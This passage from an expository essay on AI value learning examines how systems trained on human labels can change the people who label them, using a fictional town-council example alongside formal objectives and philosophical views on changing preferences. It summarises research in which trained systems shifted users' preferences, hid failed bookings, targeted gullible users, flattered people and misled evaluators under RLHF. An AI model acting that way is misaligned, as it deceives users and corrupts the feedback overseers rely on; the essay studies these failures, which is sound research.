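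The difficulty is in specifying the labelling process, P(labels | U, what the system did). The system never observes U, so it can't learn from data how U gives rise to labels, and the designers have to supply the rule. Suppose they think it equally likely that Ana's true value for the car park is 30 or 95, and she marks it 95 after the campaign. If their rule is that her mark matches her true value nine times out of ten whatever the system does, the probability that her true value is 95 rises to 0.9. If their rule is that anyone would give 95 after such a campaign, the probability stays at 0.5. The designers can't tell from her mark which rule is right. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this problem in inferring preferences from behaviour, and here the system's own actions also influence the labels.

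One common suggestion is to assume that people act roughly rationally in pursuit of what they want. Everitt and colleagues object that the answers of a person the system has manipulated need not be rational in that sense. A wrong rule for interpreting labels can also lead the system to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

Counterfactual labels remove the need to specify this rule, because they replace the unobservable U with the labels Ana would have given without the system. The system can learn from experience how she comes to give labels. But the labels also include any mistakes she would have made anyway. If she would have misunderstood the council's accounts without the system, direct learning could in principle correct for that, but counterfactual labels would not.

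*Value learners & wireheading* suggests a cruder fix. The system predicts future labels with a model in which its actions cannot change the labeller. The model doesn't otherwise need to be accurate. The essay describes this as a strange kind of doublethink. The fix removes the reason to run the campaign, but if a campaign happens anyway, the system will take the resulting labels at face value.

### What uninfluenceable learning still permits

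A system with an uninfluenceable learning process may still interfere with Ana. Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions (adapted here to labels), the only incentive such a system can have concerning the labels is to make them more informative. That would often be welcome, but they note that the system might forcibly interrogate the user to do it.

A reader of *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* raised a more basic objection. Suppose a learning process always settles on a reward function that counts the human teacher's smiles. No action can change which function it learns, so the process meets the definition of uninfluenceability, yet the system gains by giving the teacher drugs that cause smiling. As with L, the system can't influence which utility function it learns, but that function may still reward changing people. The reader concluded that the definition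 needs further conditions to separate the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment. The reader also recommended looking for safeguards in the actual environment before building them into the system's assumptions. For the council, that could mean having people who don't answer to the planner choose what Ana reads and collect her labels.

Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, returned to the interesting question, as he called it, of how present people would rate futures in which their values have changed. If Ana's present utility function gives low scores to futures in which the council has manipulated her, even fixed labels will discourage manipulation. The designers would have to ask her about such futures, since ordinary descriptions of towns don't mention manipulation.

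Making the learning process uninfluenceable also makes mistakes harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable one must get a great deal right in advance. Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the system uses an uninfluenceable process but plans as if nobody will change it. The system can prepare for what Ana may tell it in June, because those labels are part of the process, and it has no incentive to stop the council from replacing a process that goes wrong. Hibbard's 2012 design also periodically relearns its utility function, whether or not the change scores well under the current one. Hibbard thought this necessary to keep up with people as they change, but warned that letting the utility function evolve could carry risks of its own,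 and noted that the proofs about agents preserving their utility functions don't cover this case.

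## Cases in which trained systems changed their own feedback

To show that a system influences its labellers, an experiment has to connect three steps: people's ratings shape the system, the system changes those people, and the change affects their next ratings. Researchers have connected all three in simulations, but with real people they have so far tested only parts of this sequence.

### Recommenders and simulated users

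Carroll and colleagues (2022) simulated recommender-system users whose preferences they could observe directly. They represented each user's preferences as a direction in degrees, and most users started near 130. Users engaged more with items that better matched their direction. Over time, their preferences drifted towards ones they expected the recommender's selection to satisfy. Users whose preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees also chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage.

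A recommender that planned for long-term engagement drove users' preferences into one narrow region. A recommender that maximised only immediate engagement did the same to a much lesser degree. With random recommendations, users' preferences drifted the other way.

Carroll and colleagues then trained both kinds of recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences. The new objective added two scores to current engagement: how engaging the chosen items would have been under the user's initial preferences, and under the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations.

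| Recommender | Engagement under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under preferences formed with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement, but with items that were worthless by its users' initial preferences. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The gains in the last two columns are less surprising, because the penalised objective rewards them directly.

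A real service can't observe preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a network on records of what users saw and chose. The network predicted each choice by estimating the user's preferences and then applying an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. When they trained recommenders on this model instead of the simulated users, the penalty still worked. The model also correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. Its estimate of the penalised recommender's total across the three measures was close, at 15.15 against a true 15.52. But it greatly overestimated the total for the unpenalised recommender, which most needed checking, at 7.17 against a true 3.36.

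In this experiment, preferences changed, not just labels. However, the experimenters wrote the rules by which preferences changed, and deliberately chose a setting in which changing them would be rewarded. Their result shows that a system trained for engagement can learn to change preferences when doing so is rewarded, but not how often that is the case with real users.

### Language models and simulated ratings

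Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and tuned it over several rounds. The chatbot discussed personal problems, booked tickets, advised on risky choices and answered political questions. In each setting, the simulated users tended to reward some kind of bad behaviour.

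Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful wishes, conceal failed bookings, play down risks and agree with political views, however extreme.

The ratings rose for different reasons in different settings. In the booking task, users gave good ratings because they falsely believed the booking had gone through. In the advice task, the chatbot changed what users did, and a pleasant experience afterwards improved their ratings. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. In the other two settings, users wanted agreement from the start, so the chatbot only had to discover what they would reward. No conversation had more than two turns, so the experiment could not show a lasting change in anyone's preferences.

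Most real users would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging their worst impulses. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the personal-problems experiment with only 2 per cent of users who would. The background information about these users contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage the worst impulses of users whose information contained such hints, and behaved well with nearly everyone else.

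A developer would find this manipulation hard to notice, because the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but did improve the test scores. Using another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

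### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects real evaluators. In their study, 35 people had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage, and 10 students had ten minutes to check each computer program. The evaluators judged outputs from a model before and after this training, without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

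Training used three rewards in place of human approval. For the passages, one reward model imitated earlier evaluators of the same kind of answer, and another learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that they approved |
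|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, earlier evaluators | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs became hardly any more correct. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They were trying at least as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes on the passages before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards were the cause.

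The trained models gave more coherent arguments for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. The evaluators still wanted to find the right answer, but the models changed their beliefs about particular outputs. The models were not trained on these evaluators' verdicts, so their skill at winning approval carried over to new people. If the council trained its planner on Ana's marks and also let it write the descriptions she reads, the planner might similarly learn to write descriptions that make bad towns look good.

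### A chatbot update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too eager to please and agree with users (sycophantic). The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to roll it back three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

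User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it appeared to like it. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

In this case, real ratings helped shape a widely used system. But OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. It also published no measurements of whether the update changed what users wanted or how they rated answers, so users may have liked agreement all along.

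Ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, suggest that the same incentive exists elsewhere. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave favourable ratings, at least in the short term, to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. It warns that training on such ratings could encourage disempowering behaviour. The ratings cannot show whether the conversations changed what users rated favourably.

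### How flattery affects judgements and ratings

Researchers can settle that question by choosing at random who gets flattered. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each talked with GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past. The experimenters instructed one version of the model to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

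After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a 7-point scale than the other group did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the answers 9 per cent higher and their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13 per cent higher.

The flattering chatbot changed people's judgement of their own conduct and received better ratings. The experiment doesn't show that the change in judgement caused the better ratings, because people may simply enjoy approval. It also had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may have come from the disapproving version making people feel guilty or annoyed. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took supposedly neutral answers as approval.

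The version published in 2026 added an experiment in which 801 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read advice about it. Some were told that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted the source less, but flattery affected both groups' judgement about equally. Telling Ana that a machine wrote the campaign for the car park might therefore do little to protect her.

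### Following people for weeks

Three randomised trials have since followed people for three or four weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters, such as relationships and habits, over three weeks.

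People generally preferred to ask close friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70, but spent about as much time with other people. These effects are small, but they are better evidence about flattery itself than those from the comparison with a disapproving chatbot, because the neutral version neither agreed nor disagreed.

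*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The experimenters assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic. Before and after the trial, participants said separately whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and with a human.

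| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| No set topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The groups differed at the start, but the effect on choosing an AI remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for this. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others missed tasks or surveys, so the figures describe fairly committed users. Shi and colleagues also recorded only stated choices and did not track whom people turned to in daily life.

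Even if people did turn to AI more often, the cause could be a change in their beliefs. In two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, people talked about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger. Those who talked to the AI, including those who had asked for a human, found its emotional support much better than they had expected. They may have wanted the same kind of support as before and learned that a chatbot could provide it, much as Ana changed her mark after learning about the swimming baths.

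A system can also change people's ratings to its own disadvantage. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of a language model to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions every weekday and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the two kinds.

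People became more attached even as they rated the conversations less engaging. Each week, they reported more sadness about their conversations ending, and the increase was steeper with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour later. A developer who collected only first-session ratings would therefore reward behaviour that users would soon like less.

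Changes over time are easy to misread, though. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examined the use of chatbots as "oracles" for subjective personal questions, including in a three-week sycophancy study. This use rose significantly among people with the sycophantic chatbot but not among those with a balanced one. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends (p = 0.990), so the rise can't be attributed to sycophancy. The paper also found that a question's wording could alter the label. People asked for their immediate preference favoured a model's original answers, but they chose a retuned model's answers more often when the question also asked them to consider self-discovery.

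### The experiment nobody has reported

None of the three long trials trained a system on its participants' ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues used instructions, and Kirk and colleagues adjusted the model directly. OpenAI does use ratings to train ChatGPT, but Shi and colleagues did not vary that training, so its contribution cannot be determined from their trial. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues measured participants again after the conversations ended, so it is unknown whether the changes lasted. There is still no direct evidence that optimising a system for real people's labels has lastingly changed what those people want.

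A direct test would give one group a system that keeps learning from the group's ratings and another group a frozen copy. Both groups would rate the same anchor items before the trial, during it and several months after it ended. The frozen copy would control for ordinary drift in people's ratings and for changes that any chatbot may cause in its users. If the first group gave its system increasingly high ratings but rated the anchors much as the second group did, the system would probably have become better at pleasing people whose standards had not changed. If the first group's anchor ratings moved further than the second group's and stayed there after the trial, the system's continued learning would be the likely cause. The experimenters would still have to rule out lasting changes in participants' beliefs and in how they used the scale.

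Such a trial would expose people to the influence it was meant to detect, so it would need limits on what the system could discuss and a rule for stopping early. Simulating the effects first, as Carroll and colleagues propose, would put nobody at risk. But their learned model of users made the most manipulative recommender look about twice as good as it was, so a simulation that found little harm would not show that a trial was safe.

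## Choosing which of a person's changing preferences to use

Suppose the council has solved every problem described so far. It knows exactly how much Ana valued each town in March and in November, with the effects of her beliefs and her use of the scale removed. It can also predict how anything the planning system does will change her. In March, she valued the tram town at 70 and a quieter one at 55. In November, she valued them at 50 and 65. The council can build only one of them, and this information doesn't determine which it should choose, or how much weight it should give to Ana's preferences ten years from now, which will depend partly on what it builds.

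Carroll and colleagues assume this kind of full knowledge in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, and they think the assumption strengthens their conclusion. If it is unclear what a system should aim at even when its designers know every preference, the difficulty comes from preference change itself, and better measurement won't remove it.

### A decision process with changing preferences

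Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system finds the world in a state s and takes an action a. The state and action determine how likely each next state s′ is, and a single reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process by adding θ, the person's cognitive state. The extended process has a set of world states, a set of cognitive states, a set of actions and two rules:

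T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state

R_θ(s, a, s′) = the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give to the step

Because T covers θ, an action can change the person as well as the world. Under R, any version of the person can judge any step, including steps a different version lives through. For example, March Ana can give a low rating to a life that November Ana enjoys.

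A policy is optimal for a given θ if it maximizes expected total reward under that θ's reward function. If one policy is optimal for every θ that the person could reach, the designers can use it without choosing a θ. Otherwise, the process is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous, and the designers have to choose which θ to use to evaluate each step.

Treating θ as part of the world state would allow a single reward function, just as adding "Ana has a small child" to the description turned her change of mind into a constant preference, but the designers would still have to choose which preferences that function uses. The most natural reading is that it scores each step by the preferences the person has at the time, which is itself a questionable choice. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the designers have chosen, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one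 with fixed rewards, by including the whole history in the state and giving the whole reward at the end, but this doesn't help them choose.

### Bob, Diana and Derek

Bob is the person in the earlier example about conspiracy theories. At each step, his AI system can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or returns him to it. By his original preferences, a step with conspiracy theories is worth −100 and a step without them 10. By a conspiracy theorist's preferences, they are worth 100 and −100. Over ten steps, the totals are:

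| What the system does | By Bob's original preferences | By a conspiracy theorist's preferences | By the preferences he has at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories every time | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

The 800 in the last column is the sum of one step at −100 and nine at 100. Someone could conclude from this total that the system should convert Bob, since he will be satisfied for nearly the whole period. That conclusion assumes that satisfaction can be added up over time and that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Either Bob could also exaggerate his numbers to change the result. If the original Bob knew how the system used them, he could declare the first step worth −1,000, which would lower the total to −100 and protect him from conversion. The conspiracy theorist could then declare each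 later step worth 200 and raise the total back to 800. Carroll and colleagues point out that the two could keep doing this indefinitely.

They then give another example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would want Bob left alone. No formula that uses only the states, actions, probabilities and rewards can recommend both, because these are identical in the two cases. One could reply that the model is incomplete and should include whatever makes the cases different, such as whether the influence works by misleading the person. Carroll and colleagues accept some of this, but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant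 from people as rewards. It is also debatable whether the trainer should nudge Diana, since she may have every right to be left alone.

Derek, the would-be poet, has the opposite problem to Bob's. He wants the change now but suffers after it. If his assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, every step scores well by his original ambition but −10 by the preferences he has at the time.

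### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. In the table, R(t; θ) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ assigns to step t. The person's cognitive state is θ₀ at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H at the end. The sums run over all steps, and the system maximises the expected value of its objective. "Inaction" is the policy of doing nothing at every step.

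| Objective | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(t; θ_t) | Often rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final | Σ R(t; θ_H) | Ignores every earlier objection, so it allows almost any influence |
| Initial | Σ R(t; θ₀) | Entrenches early preferences, and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural-shift | Σ Σ P(θ_t = θ given inaction) × R(t; θ), summed over steps and over θ | Gives up on helping people improve beyond how they would have developed anyway |
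| Constrained | Σ R(t; θ_t), using only policies under which θ develops as it would under inaction | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Myopic | R(t; θ_t) for the current step only | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged | Σ R(t; θ*) for one chosen θ* | Somebody has to choose θ* |
| Unanimous improvement | For every reachable θ, Σ R(t; θ) is at least as high as under inaction, and no other such policy is better for one θ without being worse for another | Any strong disagreement between versions of the person can rule out everything except inaction |

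Several of these objectives resemble existing practice. A recommender trained on clicks roughly follows the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to the final objective when raters judge an answer after reading it, since by then the answer may already have persuaded or flattered them. Learning a reward model first and optimising it afterwards, as the council plans to do with Ana's marks, is close to the initial objective.

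Only the constrained objective and unanimous improvement are sure to leave both Bob and Derek alone. Under the real-time objective, the assistant leaves Derek alone but converts Bob to conspiracy theories. Under the initial, natural-shift and myopic objectives, it pushes Derek into poetry but leaves Bob alone, provided he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. Under the final objective, it converts Bob, and it scores highest with Derek by pushing him into poetry at every step except the last. When it stops, Derek goes back to longing for poetry, so he approves of all the time he spent hating it.

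The two cautious objectives also leave Diana on the sofa. Unanimous improvement can be too permissive as well as too strict. Suppose Ana values the present town at 40 by both her March and her November preferences. Both sets of preferences then favour the tram town (70 and 50) and the quieter town (55 and 65) over the present one, but they disagree about which of the two is better. The rule allows either plan, so it doesn't help the council choose between them. Now suppose the system could also turn Ana into a keen motorist who would value the present town at 45, the tram town at 30 and the quieter town at 35. The rule then rejects both plans because of preferences Ana may never have.

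The privileged objective avoids the conflict if designers can say which θ to privilege. A well-known candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways to find such preferences, but doubt both. The designers could correct Ana's actual marks for every bias, which would require a complete model of her mistakes. Or they could put her in a condition where she makes no mistakes, but no real person can reach it; the ideal judge that the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952, for example, had to be omniscient.

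The objectives also need different labels. The initial objective needs only the marks Ana gives before the system acts. The real-time objective needs a mark from her at every step, and the final objective needs her to mark the whole period once it ends. For the natural-shift and constrained objectives, the council must also estimate how she would have changed without the system. Unanimous improvement needs marks from every version of Ana that the system could produce, which no single labeller can supply.

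Carroll and colleagues suggest grouping people by cognitive state, learning one reward function for each group, and using records of people moving between groups to predict how a person will change. The council, for example, might ask residents who already have children, or who have lived beside a tram. This method assumes that two people in the same cognitive state would give the same marks. That is more plausible when the state is described in great detail, but then few people share it.

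### What happens when the first labels stay in force

Fixed labels can entrench the labeller's early preferences, even though they seem like the safest option because a system that judges every future by its current utility function gains nothing from changing the labels. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers collect his labels, a system trained on them would aim to show him conspiracy theories for ever. If he somehow stopped believing them, the system's best policy would be to convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Collecting new labels every year wouldn't necessarily help, because the converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

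A system can also protect old preferences by keeping people away from experiences that might change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup, and each soup needs three onions and one plate. The person likes handling plates and is at first indifferent to onions, but comes to enjoy whatever they do. In the model, a single delivery raises the weight on onions from zero to one half. A robot that serves the person's original preferences would stop them from putting an onion in a pot, even when doing so would help with the soup. Similarly, if Ana gave high marks in March to towns whose residents go out late, the planner might leave out the quiet square where those residents could discover that they prefer staying in.

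The March labels also become less relevant as the town changes. Ana can't have labelled a form of transport that didn't exist in March, so for anything new the council relies on the model's estimate of how she would have labelled it then.

Fixed labels can even give a system a reason to change the person, as with Derek. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one, which scores −1. An assistant that serves his initial preferences can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, which scores a perfect 0 by his original preferences and −5 by his new, anxious ones. The assistant makes him anxious only because that is the easiest way to get him to drink the amount he originally wanted.

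### Desires from the past

Derek's story is adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit considers someone who wanted more than anything to be a poet when young, and who no longer cares about it. The young person wanted to be a poet whether or not the desire lasted. Parfit asks whether that desire gives the older person any reason to write poems now. Most people would say no, but most also think they have reason now to provide for what they will want in old age. It is hard to explain why future desires should count if past ones don't. A theory that treats every part of a life alike would have to count both.

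Many desires are conditional in Parfit's sense. Someone who wants to swim this evening usually wants to swim only if they still feel like it then. Ana's liking for late trams may be conditional, because she wanted them for her own evenings out. Her wish that the town should house its poorest residents probably isn't, because she would want that even if she knew that she would one day stop caring. A single mark of 70 combines both kinds of desire. Under a labelling scheme that followed Parfit, Ana would therefore say after each mark which features she wants regardless of whether she goes on wanting them. When a preference disappeared, she would also say whether she now thinks it was mistaken or has merely lost interest. It seems easier to set aside a wish that she has come to reject for reasons than one she has lost interest in.

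Some people want their early preferences to bind them. Parfit describes a young Russian who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age, he asks. His wife may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he is no longer there to do it. Carroll and colleagues begin their paper with a milder case, in which Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that instruction and order a takeaway.

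If a system always followed the latest instruction, people could not make such commitments, and if it always followed the earliest, they could never get out of them. A labelling scheme could record each commitment separately from ordinary marks, with its date, what it covers, how long it should last and what would release the person from it. That works only for changes that people see coming, so it would not have helped Ana, who did not plan for a baby in March.

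### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving every self some weight. In a simple version with three selves,

value of an option = w₁ × value to the past self + w₂ × value to the present self + w₃ × value to the future self

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose the council forecasts that in ten years Ana will value the tram town at 40 and the quieter one at 70. With equal weights, the tram town gets (70 + 50 + 40) / 3 = 53.3 and the quiet town gets (55 + 65 + 70) / 3 = 63.3. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the tram town wins by 63 to 58.5.

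Pettigrew gives no fixed rule for the weights but suggests what they should depend on. A past self deserves more weight if it made sacrifices for its goals, so Ana's March preferences would count for more if she had spent ten years campaigning for a tram. A future self deserves more weight the more it shares the present self's beliefs, hopes and values, so near-future selves usually get more weight than distant ones. Pettigrew combines beliefs and utilities separately, so the council can use Ana's better-informed November estimate of the risk to the swimming baths whatever weight it gives to her March wishes.

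Weighting also limits, but doesn't remove, what a system can gain by changing people. In the earlier example, Ana marks a park at 80 and a car park at 30, but would mark the car park at 95 after a publicity campaign. If her future self gets weight w and her present self gets the rest, the car park is worth 30 + 65w, which exceeds 80 only when w is above about 0.77. A campaign that changed her deeply would also reduce her future self's weight, because that self would have less in common with her present one. But if the council recalculated the weights every year, a slow campaign would largely avoid this reduction, because Ana would change little from one year to the next.

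To apply this, the council would need marks for the same towns at several dates, a forecast of Ana's future marks under each plan, and evidence for the weights. To get that evidence, it could ask what she gave up for her earlier aims, and give her the same questionnaire every year to measure how much her beliefs and values overlap over time. The marks would also need to be on a common scale, which anchor states can provide only if their value to her doesn't change. If Ana sets the weights herself, her answer may depend on which month the council asks her.

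### Whether there is one utility function to find

All of these proposals assume that each of Ana's selves has definite preferences. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to online discussions of AI safety, read Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* and doubted that there is a single utility function to learn. The essay supposes that designers have unlimited data, including how a person would behave in any simulated world with false memories of their life so far. Dai thought that even these experiments would fail, because the false memories would themselves change the person's values.

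After Shah proposed starting from the person as they are now, Dai suggested learning the utility function in two stages. The system would first learn how the person wants their life to go while they are still working out their values. They might want a safe and supportive place to think, other people to talk to, and help from an AI that doesn't otherwise put strong pressure on them. The system would then predict the lives that fit these wishes and learn the full utility function only from those. This replaces the question of which Ana to serve with the question of which ways of changing she accepts.

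Shah replied that the plan assumes people can be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. For instance, they might say they want freedom from manipulation when they would have been better off letting the AI argue with them about what they care about. Dai conceded the point, and said he wanted such freedom only because he didn't know how to let an AI influence his values safely. Shah also suspected that even carefully considered goals depend on which arguments a person happens to hear. Another participant hoped that those arguments would rarely make something very important to a person stop mattering at all, as long as nobody was trying to manipulate the person.

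The council could partly test whether that hope is justified. It could give groups of similar residents the same arguments about trams in different orders, or different selections of those arguments, let them deliberate for some weeks and compare their final marks. If the groups converged, there would be something stable to learn, at least about trams. Otherwise, the spread of marks would show how much the arguments leave unsettled. The council could not learn this from Ana's labels alone, because she can go through only one such history. The council would also need labels for a new kind of item. Ana has so far judged only towns, but in Dai's first stage she would judge ways of making up her mind, such as reading the council's accounts, talking to her neighbours or watching a publicity film.

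One reader drew a less gloomy conclusion from the inconsistency of human values. He cited the researcher Eric Drexler's idea that huge progress may be possible by the standards of every value system people hold. If so, unanimous improvement could justify much more than it does for Bob and Derek. Ana, for example, would probably welcome cleaner air under both her March and her November preferences.

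### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks, in which people are willing to trade off their values on a single scale. For a general-purpose assistant, it argues, preferences change too much and depend too heavily on context to serve as the target. The paper proposes that such a system should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and that other systems should meet standards suited to their own roles. Everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards.

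Considering the AI's role handles Bob and Diana better than a formula that uses only their rewards, because the rewards leave the role out. A personal trainer's job includes nudging people who would rather stay on the sofa, provided they signed up for it, but a general assistant's job does not include converting users to conspiracy theories. Similarly, a human town planner would not normally decide which Ana is the real one. We would expect the planner to consult the residents, explain who gains and who loses, and refrain from running a publicity campaign for the planner's own scheme.

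The labels would be judgments about conduct, such as whether a planner should have gone ahead after half a street changed its mind, rather than one resident's marks for 2,000 towns. The council would collect these judgments, and the reasons for them, from everybody affected, and it would need a procedure for reaching agreement when the judgments conflict. The result would be a set of standards for the planner's behaviour, which might not rank the tram town against the quieter one. Somebody would still have to choose between the two, although the standards could give that choice to the residents.

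Norms also change, and systems can influence them. Carroll and colleagues note that θ could represent the combined preferences of a whole group, which raises the same questions. A planner that gradually persuaded the town that planners may campaign would meet the new standard. Agreement among many people is probably harder to shift than one person's taste, but the recommenders and chatbots discussed earlier reach many people at once.

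### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that influence on preferences is normal and unavoidable, and ask how to govern it. They criticise unanimous improvement because inaction always satisfies it, so in practice it would probably often lead to inaction. Under their proposal, constructive alignment, the system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over a whole history, but may use only policies that respect five limits on how it changes the person.

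They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. Ana may want a late tram tonight, need a short journey to work, think of herself as a good neighbour and value fairness. A tram past her neighbours' bedrooms would serve some of these preferences better than others, and a single label doesn't distinguish between the layers. In the table below, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of the period, and ε, δ and B are tolerances that somebody has to set.

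| Limit | Requirement | What the council would have to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The total conflict between layers, with later conflict discounted if appropriate, stays below ε | Separate rankings of the same towns for each layer, repeated over time |
| Reflective endorsement | Judged by θ_T, dissatisfaction with the whole history stays below ε | Ana's verdict at the end, including which changes she would make to what happened |
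| Bounded influence | The gap between her preferences and a baseline stays below δ at each step and below B in total | Repeated marks from her, and an estimate of the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | The expected error in factual beliefs that shape her preferences does not rise | Her beliefs about matters such as the swimming baths, and the facts to check them against |
| Empowerment | The less certain the system is about her preferences, the more it favours keeping her options open | How uncertain the estimates are, and which choices each plan would close off |

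The limits have to be used together. Reflective endorsement, like the final objective, relies on the final self, so a converted Bob would pass it easily. Bounded influence could prevent the conversion, as could epistemic integrity if the theories are false. But the formula for bounded influence compares average preferences, so it can miss large changes. A system with a one-in-ten chance of converting Bob would move the average only a tenth of the distance, and a system equally likely to push someone in either of two opposite directions might not move it at all. The designers could fix this by also limiting how far preferences move in each possible history.

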